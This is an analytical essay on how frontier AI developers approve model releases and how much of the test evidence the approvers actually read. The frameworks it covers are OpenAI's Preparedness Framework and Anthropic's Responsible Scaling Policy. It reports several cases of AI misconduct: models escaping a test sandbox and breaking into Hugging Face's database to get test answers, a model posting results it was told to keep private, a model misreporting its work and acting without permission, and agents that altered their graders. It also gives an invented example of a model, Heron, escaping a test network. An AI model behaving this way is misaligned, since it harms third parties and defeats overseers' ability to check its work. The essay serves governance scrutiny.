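# How frontier AI releases are approved, and whether the people who sign off review the evidence

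## What is a release approval, and what could it mean to review the evidence?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. The best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The same model can draft a contract, write software and explain a chemistry procedure, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it. Before a developer lets more people use a new model, someone at the company has to approve it. This decision is the release approval, and giving it is the sign-off. Whoever signs off accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place.

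Many developers have published a policy on how they approve releases. These policies are generally called safety frameworks, though developers use their own names, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A safety framework covers dangerous capabilities, the safeguards they require, and who decides. The evaluation group METR compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

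*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how ordinary risk management works. People first identify what could go wrong and analyse how likely and how bad it would be, and then someone judges whether the risk is acceptable. Release approval is that judgement, and in a large company the person who makes it has usually not done the analysis, so they rely on what others have written down.

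### The stages of release

In practice, companies approve a model's release in stages rather than all at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees, and external use), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. A company can allow external use by a few chosen customers without opening the model to everybody, so it makes sense to count four approvals: for continued training, staff use, limited access and public release.

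Approval at the training stage is the newest of these ideas. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model does what its developers intend. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

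A model that only staff can use may still cause harm outside the company. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, models without their usual guardrails escaped an isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private and posted them publicly on GitHub. The public had access to none of these models. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, which OpenAI's scheme would classify as research, so the boundary between research and staff use is less clear than the labels suggest.

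When access to a model is limited, the approver is judging the customers as well as the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, allows an argument based on "trust-based access", which is that the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm in question. That argument no longer applies once the model is released publicly, because anyone can sign up.

Sometimes a company decides not to release a model. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026. Internal tests had found the model less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to proceed without asking the user's permission.

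### The papers, and who writes them

The person who signs might receive evaluation results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile automated test scores, plus any observations that affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. A companion Safeguards Report covers the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. Other developers use different titles, but most need both kinds of report, because the risk from a dangerous ability depends on how strong the safeguards are. The full evaluation record is larger than either report. It includes the data and the transcripts, which are step-by-step logs of the model's inputs, reasoning, tool use and tool results.

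Incident records describe events in which a model or a safeguard failed, in testing or in use. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its response teams investigate the cause, scope and impact of an incident, and may write a retrospective if they see a need for one. Serious incidents then feed into the risk assessment "if applicable". The decider can therefore learn of an incident from a separate document or from a brief mention in an assessment written by someone else.

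All of these come from inside the company. Outside testers also write reports, but the developer controls what they can see. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that, depending on the assessment, they can get saved versions of a model from partway through training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Apollo will write and publish two reports. Its terms, reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of the published reports may therefore see Apollo's conclusions without all the evidence for them.

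The system card is the public report on tests and safeguards that a developer issues at release. A reviewer may see a draft, but the developer writes it for outsiders, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes to protect intellectual property or safety. A reviewer who has read only the draft may therefore know little more than the public will after release.

The safety case needs more explaining, because it is an argument and the other papers are mostly findings. It is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace it to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The writer puts a claim at the top, breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to those. Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the danger of scheming, which is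 the covert pursuit of aims the developer did not intend. It runs roughly like this:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need both the stealth of a top human operator and a working awareness of its own situation.
- Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- So it cannot cause severe harm in this way.

The form is useful because a critic can see which step to attack. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) challenged the first step. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. Access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary checks were enough. On the second step, they judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weak support to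 the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use. They also could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it purely as research.

That last uncertainty matters for any safety case. Feakins and colleagues use the engineers' term "paper safety" for a case that people write to confirm a decision they have already made. OpenAI says it is building towards safety cases, and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

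### Testing, advising, deciding, overseeing

Public accounts often blur the four roles involved with these papers. Testers produce the evidence. Advisers, usually a committee, weigh it and make a recommendation. The decider signs the approval and accepts the residual risk. Overseers, often a board committee, check how the decider has used that power, usually afterwards. At OpenAI, for example, an advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

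A company might announce that its "safety committee reviewed the model". If the committee advises, it may have read everything and still had no power to stop the release. If it oversees, it may have met after the model was out. In both cases, readers can't tell from the announcement what the decider read, and the decider may have received the committee's recommendation without reading the evidence behind it. One person can also hold two of the roles, such as a head of safety who both runs the tests and sits on the advisory committee, so that one fewer person reviews the evidence than the organisation chart implies.

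### Four levels of review

"Reviewed" is the other slippery word in that announcement. It can cover anything from opening an email to a month of work. Four levels are worth separating:

1. Receiving the papers. Somebody sent them and they arrived.
2. Reading a summary, such as a cover note, a slide deck or the advisory committee's recommendation.
3. Reading the full reports, including the limitations sections and appendices.
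4. Examining the underlying data or transcripts, to check whether the reports describe them correctly.

Level two is common well beyond executives. At OpenAI, for example, employees may ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

The gap between levels three and four is easy to underrate. A full report can be long, careful and honest, and still rest on scores that hide what happened. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the example of two coding agents that get the same failing score, one for a small syntax error and the other for deleting an entire branch of the project. Good scores can mislead too, because some agents have passed tests by looking up the answers or altering the code that graded them. Evaluators can also fool themselves.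 *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that the official agent for the TAU-bench benchmark had real test questions among its worked examples, which the evaluators discovered from the logs after they had finished evaluating the agent.

But nobody can read all the logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation with 40 challenges, ten runs at each, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run (a token is a word or part of one), so one evaluation of one model can produce up to a billion tokens. The paper recommends reading a sample and using automated scanners for the rest, with people checking the scanners because they can miss things. When the researchers searched transcripts for phrases that signal a refusal, they found a few cases but missed others, because models refuse in many different words. When OpenAI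 monitors its training runs, AI reviewers go through the model's reasoning and actions, and people look at what the AI reviewers escalate, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. For a person, level four therefore has to mean looking at a selection of the logs, and it matters a good deal who selected them.

### How a finding gets lost

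In this invented example, a developer wants to launch a model called Heron. Testers give Heron 400 attempts at hacking exercises in an environment meant to have no internet connection. The company decided in advance that a success rate of 50 per cent would count as dangerous. In six attempts, Heron finds a gap in the network settings, reaches the internet and copies a published solution. The test software logs each of these as a connection error, so a tester reasonably leaves them out of the score. Heron solves 150 of the other 394, or 38 per cent.

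The tester lists the six exclusions in an appendix. An engineer closes the gap the same afternoon and files it as a configuration fault, so nobody opens an incident record. A manager summarises the sixty pages in one, reporting that Heron scored 38 per cent against a threshold of 50, with minor technical problems since resolved. The advisory committee recommends approval. The executive who signs receives the documents with the committee's note on top.

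At level one, the executive has all of this material but doesn't know what it contains. At level two, she knows that 38 is less than 50. At level three, she can find the appendix and ask why a test with no internet connection produced connection errors. She can't see for herself that the model broke out until level four, and even then she could easily miss it. If she reads 20 of the 400 transcripts at random, she has about a 27 per cent chance of finding any of the six that show it. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling runs with error messages, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, either of which would probably lead her straight to the problem.

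Each person in this story honestly answered whether Heron had crossed the threshold, but that was not the useful thing to know.

It doesn't follow that every executive should read transcripts. A specialist may understand them far better, and a decider who trusts that specialist may have good reason to stop at the summary. Time is also short. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months to review a single safety case, without the engineering documents that would normally support it, while OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks. Does any rule set how closely the person who signs must examine the evidence? The requirement could come from the company's framework, a statute, or a court applying the duties that bind public officials. Otherwise, it could depend on how much time the executive has that day.

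## Who decides at OpenAI, and what must they read?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a frontier model, or picks someone else to decide. This rule is in Appendix B of the second version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in April 2025. It doesn't require whoever decides to read the test results. A committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for reviewing the evidence, but the chief executive can decide without the group.

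### From test scores to a recommendation

The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities that could lead to such harm. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. For example, a model is High in biology if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological threat. It is Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

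Before a release, staff run a set of automated tests. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, and reaching it suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold. The advisory group receives the results in the Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might mean testing by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside evaluator. If the scores stay low, the group may recommend no further action, and the Capabilities Report could then be the only document about the model that it sees.

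Heron, the invented model that broke out of its test environment, would probably take this last route, because its score was below the threshold. Its six escapes to the internet surely belong among the "noteworthy observations" in the Capabilities Report, but they will appear there only if whoever compiles the report has noticed them. OpenAI has a separate research category for models that undermine their own safeguards, but a finding there leads to extra requirements only if the model is already rated High or Critical in one of the three main areas.

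When a model does cross a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which should include any notable limitations of the information in it. The group weighs the two reports together with OpenAI's account of how the harm could come about, and with the risk that other companies' models already create. It can then make one of three findings:

1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommends deployment.
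2. It wants further evaluation of whether the safeguards work.
3. It finds that the safeguards are not sufficient, and recommends different conditions of release or better safeguards.

None of these is an outright refusal. Even the third includes a way to proceed, and OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Because "sufficiently minimise" has no numerical threshold, two careful people could read the same reports and disagree, so it matters who has read them.

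### What Appendix B requires

For each deployment the framework covers, the advisory group is responsible for "reviewing relevant reports and all other relevant materials". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced version 2, describes this review more narrowly, mentioning only the two reports. Read literally, "all other relevant materials" could include transcripts, incident records and dissenting notes from testers.

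But the duty falls on the group, not on each member. The group would have done its review if one member read everything, including the appendices, and described it to the others. The framework doesn't say how many members must take part. The chair of the group (SAG) "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", which seems to let the chair settle a recommendation more or less alone.

There is no minimum reading time either. The only provision about speed is a fast track, which lets OpenAI ask the group to process a report urgently. It is meant for risks that develop suddenly, such as a new discovery about a model's safety, not for delayed launches.

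The framework also doesn't require anyone to read incident records, though the advisory group could still learn of some incidents. A serious incident would presumably count as relevant material. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working, and its list of possible evidence about safeguards includes jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) from earlier deployments. I expect the group would hear about a famous incident. It might not hear about an obscure one like Heron's, which an engineer had filed as a configuration fault, because nobody in the group would know to ask about it.

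The chief executive, or "a person designated by them", then makes the final decision and accepts the residual risk. Appendix B doesn't limit whom the chief executive can designate, so the delegate could be a biosecurity expert or the person in charge of the product launch. The decision is to be "informed by SAG's recommendations". Reading only the recommendation, which is level two of the four levels of review, is enough to meet this requirement.

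Under Appendix B, the leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation", which means the group cannot "filibuster". That is reasonable, because a committee that could block a release by never finishing its work would have a veto that nobody meant to give it. But the permission isn't limited to cases of delay, and when the chief executive decides without the group, nothing requires him to make up for the missing advice by reading the reports himself.

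The leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the leadership may renew. The people who might have to tell the chief executive to hold a launch therefore depend on him, or on his delegate, for their seats. This is a normal way to staff a company committee, and advisers who work at OpenAI will know things about the model that outsiders don't. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence, but doesn't have to.

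### The board's committee

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the board, is above the chief executive. Appendix B states that the committee will have "visibility into processes". It can review decisions and require reports and information from the leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary.

So the committee has a valuable right to the evidence but no duty to use it. A director with visibility into processes could also know exactly how the advisory group works without having seen a single test result for the model about to be released.

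Accounts of the committee's powers differ, partly because the powers have changed. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, it made recommendations to the full board, and its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee. According to a Dutch news report, Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, the committee could now delay a release until the model met safety criteria. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Under the resulting commitments, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Appendix B predates the restructuring and doesn't mention this power.

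The committee can stop a release, but a release doesn't need its approval. Under Appendix B, a model can reach the public without the committee having voted on it or read anything about it. In practice the committee may well look at every major launch, but the framework doesn't make the launch wait until it has. *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*, from the Argentine broadcaster Cadena 3, is therefore partly misleading when it describes the committee as having the last word on whether OpenAI releases new models.

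The committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, gained a knowledgeable reader in September 2026 when Paul Christiano joined. He helped develop the technique of training models from human feedback. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation oversees. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's reading would be hard to judge that way, because OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for a deployment decision, but not what the directors looked at beforehand.

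### How the first version differed

OpenAI adopted the first version of the framework, a beta, on 18 December 2023, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The approval chain was similar, but documents went further along it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* reported that a dedicated Preparedness team, then led by Aleksander Madry, would send the advisory group a monthly report. The group would send its recommendations to Altman and the board. Altman and his team could decide on a release, and the board could reverse their decision.

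Under version 2, the recommendations go to the leadership, and the board's committee gets visibility into the processes. The directors used to receive the recommendations too, and now they may have to ask for them, though this may make little difference if the leadership passes everything on. The reports are also now tied to deployments instead of being monthly, so the group has less reason to read about a model when nobody is planning to launch it.

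The beta also had a simpler release rule. Staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical. According to SD Times' *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks*, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower.

In version 2, OpenAI dropped the practice of re-running capability tests on the safeguarded model, calling it a "flawed approach". There is a good case for this, because a model can score low simply by refusing to answer the test questions, which tells you little about what happens when a determined user gets round the refusal. Instead, OpenAI now assesses each safeguard and how well it works. I think this is better science, but it also makes the decision depend less on a score and more on someone's judgement, and version 2 adds no requirement that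 this person read the assessment.

### A rewrite that has not yet appeared

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. The newer document refers readers back to Appendix B for deployment governance.

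OpenAI also commits to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might stop holding. This is useful because it is hard to write down what would change your mind if you haven't looked at the evidence. But the commitment is the company's, so a member of staff can write the justification and the decision-maker can accept it without examining the evidence. Recommendations from the advisory group and outside experts inform the document "as available and appropriate", so there may be none. For European purposes, the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks, but the framework doesn't require the board to read particular papers either.

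On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. Its stated reasons were the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity.

The first reason exposed a gap in what the framework covers. Version 2 mostly covers deployments, although OpenAI can choose to apply it to a model partway through development if it foresees a severe risk. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so even a careful review before deployment would have come too late. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company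 had underestimated what the model could do.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 1 September 2026, it designated Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra*, a post that still linked to version 2. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version by the start of December.

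This isn't clearly a breach, because an expectation is not a promise. But Version 2 also contains a firmer rule: if a model is Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company paused much of its work on Astra in August. Its September post has a section on the safeguards that Critical capabilities require, which OpenAI may regard as the specification. If so, the standard for its most dangerous models is in a blog post, while the framework is still written as if OpenAI had no such models. Under Appendix B, changes to the framework go to the advisory group for a recommendation before the leadership decides on them, but a blog post doesn't have to go through that process.

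### Who writes the reports now?

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate owners for biological risk and cybersecurity. The summary also said that OpenAI saw the change as streamlining before going public. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

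On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

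Both sides describe a separate leader for each subject, and disagree only over whether this still amounts to a team. The practical issue for the advisory group is who puts the findings together. The beta explicitly gave the Preparedness team the job of running evaluations and synthesising the reports, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Version 2 doesn't specify who writes the reports, so OpenAI could reorganise the team without breaking any rule in that version.

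Constantin worried that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain does. That could work, but it relies heavily on one person noticing when a finding doesn't fall under a single subject. The Hugging Face break-in is an example, since it involved both hacking skill and a model going well outside its task.

### Safety cases and stage reviews

On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. They are much stricter than Appendix B about who has to agree. According to the Chinese technology news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家), several senior leaders should review each safety case, and each of them should be able to veto the training run. thezvi lists them as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He would like the board and the technical staff to have vetoes too, so that the power isn't all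 at one level of management. The guidelines also include written dissents, in which people explain beforehand how the run might go wrong.

The leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case, and for the response to any incident, in their performance reviews. This is the closest that OpenAI has come to giving a decider a personal reason to read the evidence. A veto doesn't guarantee that its holder reads the evidence, because three people with vetoes may each assume that another has read the appendices. Someone whose pay or promotion depends on the safety case has a reason to read it, but Appendix B gives no such reason to the person who approves a release.

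The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. If it adopts the guidelines in full and leaves Appendix B unchanged, any one of three leaders could stop a model's training, but a single executive could still release the finished model against the advisory group's advice.

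OpenAI's newest statement of its rules, a November post, requires a safety review between the company's three stages. This improves on version 2, which covered internal use only in certain cases, such as an agent that substantially advanced the frontier. But under the post, the company's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed with our Safety Advisory Group". The post also uses "may" for oversight by the board's committee.

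OpenAI will now make many more stage decisions than it used to, some of them minor, and it would be sensible to send the advisory group only those that matter. If OpenAI was describing only these extra decisions, Appendix B still applies in full to every deployment it covers. But the wording could also mean that the group's review has become optional for releases. The promised rewrite would be the natural place to clarify this. Until then, OpenAI could release a model without review by the one body that has a duty to review "all other relevant materials", and cite its own published description of the process as permission.

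## Who decides at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the other developers?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety framework, approve the company's assessment of its models' risks. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an "appropriate governance function", which it doesn't name. At the other large developers, a group of senior executives usually decides, and sometimes the framework doesn't identify anybody. Anthropic and Amazon come closest to requiring decision-makers to read the evidence, because their frameworks have them review a full report. None of these frameworks requires them to look at test data or transcripts.

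### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, centres on a document called the Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. It covers what the company's models can do, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The procedure has four steps:

1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
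2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the feedback for "final review and approval". They decide whether the assessment is adequate, and what it means for development and deployment.
4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors.

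Anthropic's policy requires more of its decision-makers than OpenAI's Appendix B, under which the chief executive needs only the advisory group's recommendation. Anthropic's two decision-makers receive the full report and their colleagues' objections to it, and the policy does not provide for delegates. If both do what step three describes, they reach the third of the four levels of review, reading the full reports.

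But the policy doesn't define "review", and neither of them has to confirm having read anything. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, and some of the most awkward material is in section 5. There, Anthropic discloses that it had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. An executive who read only the executive summary might have missed these disclosures.

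Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment, and thezvi notes that Claude raised one of the same objections he did. Such a review is easy to obtain and probably worth having, though a model has an obvious limitation in judging whether models like it are safe.

Other employees can also read the report. At least 200 of them must get the unredacted text, and everyone with regular clearance gets a minimally redacted version. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance was meant to get the full text, but Anthropic narrowed this because the company was growing and some of the material was too sensitive to share so widely. The wide readership is a check because a tester who knows what happened in an evaluation can compare it with the account given to the chief executive. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy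 anonymously, without going through the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The policy doesn't specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

### Releases that fall between reports

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. When it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model. Under the policy, the four-step procedure applies to Risk Reports but not to these shorter analyses.

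The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions "based on our risk assessments". The policy doesn't list the documents this involves, and the description of this duty doesn't mention the chief executive. So Anthropic's strictest rule about what must be read applies to a periodic report, while one person could approve a particular release using unspecified documents.

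The gap between a report and a release can be several months. The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic may well have sent both executives a full set of papers on the new model, but the policy didn't require it.

If Anthropic starts using a powerful new model internally between reports, the next report must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable. This comes too late to prevent the decision, but someone who expects to explain a decision in public has a reason to look at the evidence first. The August report also has a section on a review before internal deployment, though the policy doesn't set out that review.

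### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, introduced a Capability Report and a Safeguards Report, a pair much like OpenAI's. Version 3.0 replaced them in February 2026, and in the current version their names appear only in the changelog. The Risk Report now covers the same subjects, and Anthropic still produces system cards as well.

The rewrite also changed what the executives decide. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now treats its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace.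 The executives used to ask whether the required safeguards were in place, but now they have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, which is much harder to do from a summary.

Anthropic's decisions also no longer seem to go to the board and the Trust before the company acts. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared developers' governance rules and described decisions under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy as going to both bodies first. Now the executives approve the report and then share it. The board can presumably overrule the chief executive, as any board can, but the policy gives it no specific power to reverse a release and doesn't require the company to wait for the board before releasing a model.

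An exception applies to what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already create the same danger. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Requiring their approval is sensible, since almost any release looks acceptable when compared with a reckless competitor's. The policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a "major" role, but it would probably be the chief executive and the officer, who see the report first.

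Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval when choosing the reviewers. According to thezvi, the Trust hadn't requested a review of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later provided some outside scrutiny anyway. Under the standard timetable, reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment, so the executives will usually have approved the report before they can read the review. Anthropic wants outside reviews to finish before the board and the Trust look at the report, and may require this later.

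Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the Trust requests one. Otherwise, it must do so only when a Risk Report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. One way to meet that threshold is for AI to roughly double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had concluded in its system card for Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold.

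Both statements can be true, but together they leave the review rule unclear. Unless the Trust steps in, the rule depends on a particular model crossing the threshold, and Anthropic has crossed it as a company without identifying a model that has. The policy's table of planned measures includes outside review at this threshold, but according to a footnote, the table is an overview that creates no separate plans. Anthropic could make the ambiguity harmless by commissioning a full outside review of its next report. It may also rewrite the policy again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering changes to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

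### Google DeepMind's unnamed decider

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, describes risks in detail but is vague about who approves releases. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm, and lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Staff write a residual risk assessment for any model that reaches either level, and a model at a critical level also needs a safety case. External release can go ahead only after the "appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. For misalignment and automated AI research risks, the same condition applies to high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build security infrastructure.

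The governance function that decides must consider the residual risk assessment, and a safety case if there is one. This ties the decision to these documents more firmly than OpenAI's rules do. But the framework doesn't specify whether the governance function is a committee or one person, who belongs to it, or whether its members have to read the safety case themselves.

Google DeepMind used to be a little more specific. Version 2.0, from February 2025, covered the plans that the company makes when a model nears a critical level. Those plans would be reviewed and approved by bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. "Such as" makes the councils examples, so some other body could approve a plan, and "and/or" means that one council could be enough. An outsider could not have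 worked out in advance which body would approve a given plan, or shown afterwards that the wrong one had.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework no longer even names those councils. The Future of Life Institute took the names in its comparison from version 2.0, although version 3.0 was already in force. Version 3.1 added a one-paragraph governance section, which describes the company's governance structure as comprehensive and its responsibilities as clearly defined, without listing any of them. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin but considers the update an improvement overall.

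Google's published framework doesn't specify whether the body that accepts the risk consists of safety researchers or of executives with a product to launch. There is a case for this vagueness, because Google is a large company that reorganises often, and a framework that names a council may be out of date within a year. The councils may also still exist and do careful work.

The framework also requires no decision when testing indicates that a model has reached neither kind of level, because such a model is acceptable by definition. Heron, the invented model with the low hacking score and the six unnoticed escapes to the internet, could therefore be released without any governance function considering its residual risk. One of the tracked levels covers stealth and situational awareness, which roughly means that a model can get round basic oversight and understands its own setting. Heron's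 escapes would have been relevant evidence for that level if the testers had recognised them.

For a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, the governance function can also approve a model without the full capability assessment if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even at a dangerous level of capability. That is reasonable as long as the testers are few and trusted, but it means the governance function may approve access before the main evidence exists.

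Incident records have a minor role. Google DeepMind's staff "could" consider how often related events have happened and how serious they were. Monitoring after release may lead them to revise a safety case, which they must send back to the governance function if the changes are material.

### Microsoft, Amazon and G42

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, gives the decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive documents on the model's capabilities before and after safeguards, with a recommendation on deployment. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do and to reduce the risks when preparing the recommendation. This duty is unusual and could be demanding, because it's hard to tell from a one-page summary whether a test was a serious attempt to find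 a dangerous ability. However, the framework allows a delegate to make this judgement and doesn't specify how closely they must look.

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, also from February 2025, contains the clearest instruction to review a report before deciding on a release. If a model crosses a critical threshold, the evaluators tell the senior vice-president for the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leadership then reviews and approves the planned safeguards before deployment. It also reviews the safeguards evaluation report as part of deciding whether to release the model.

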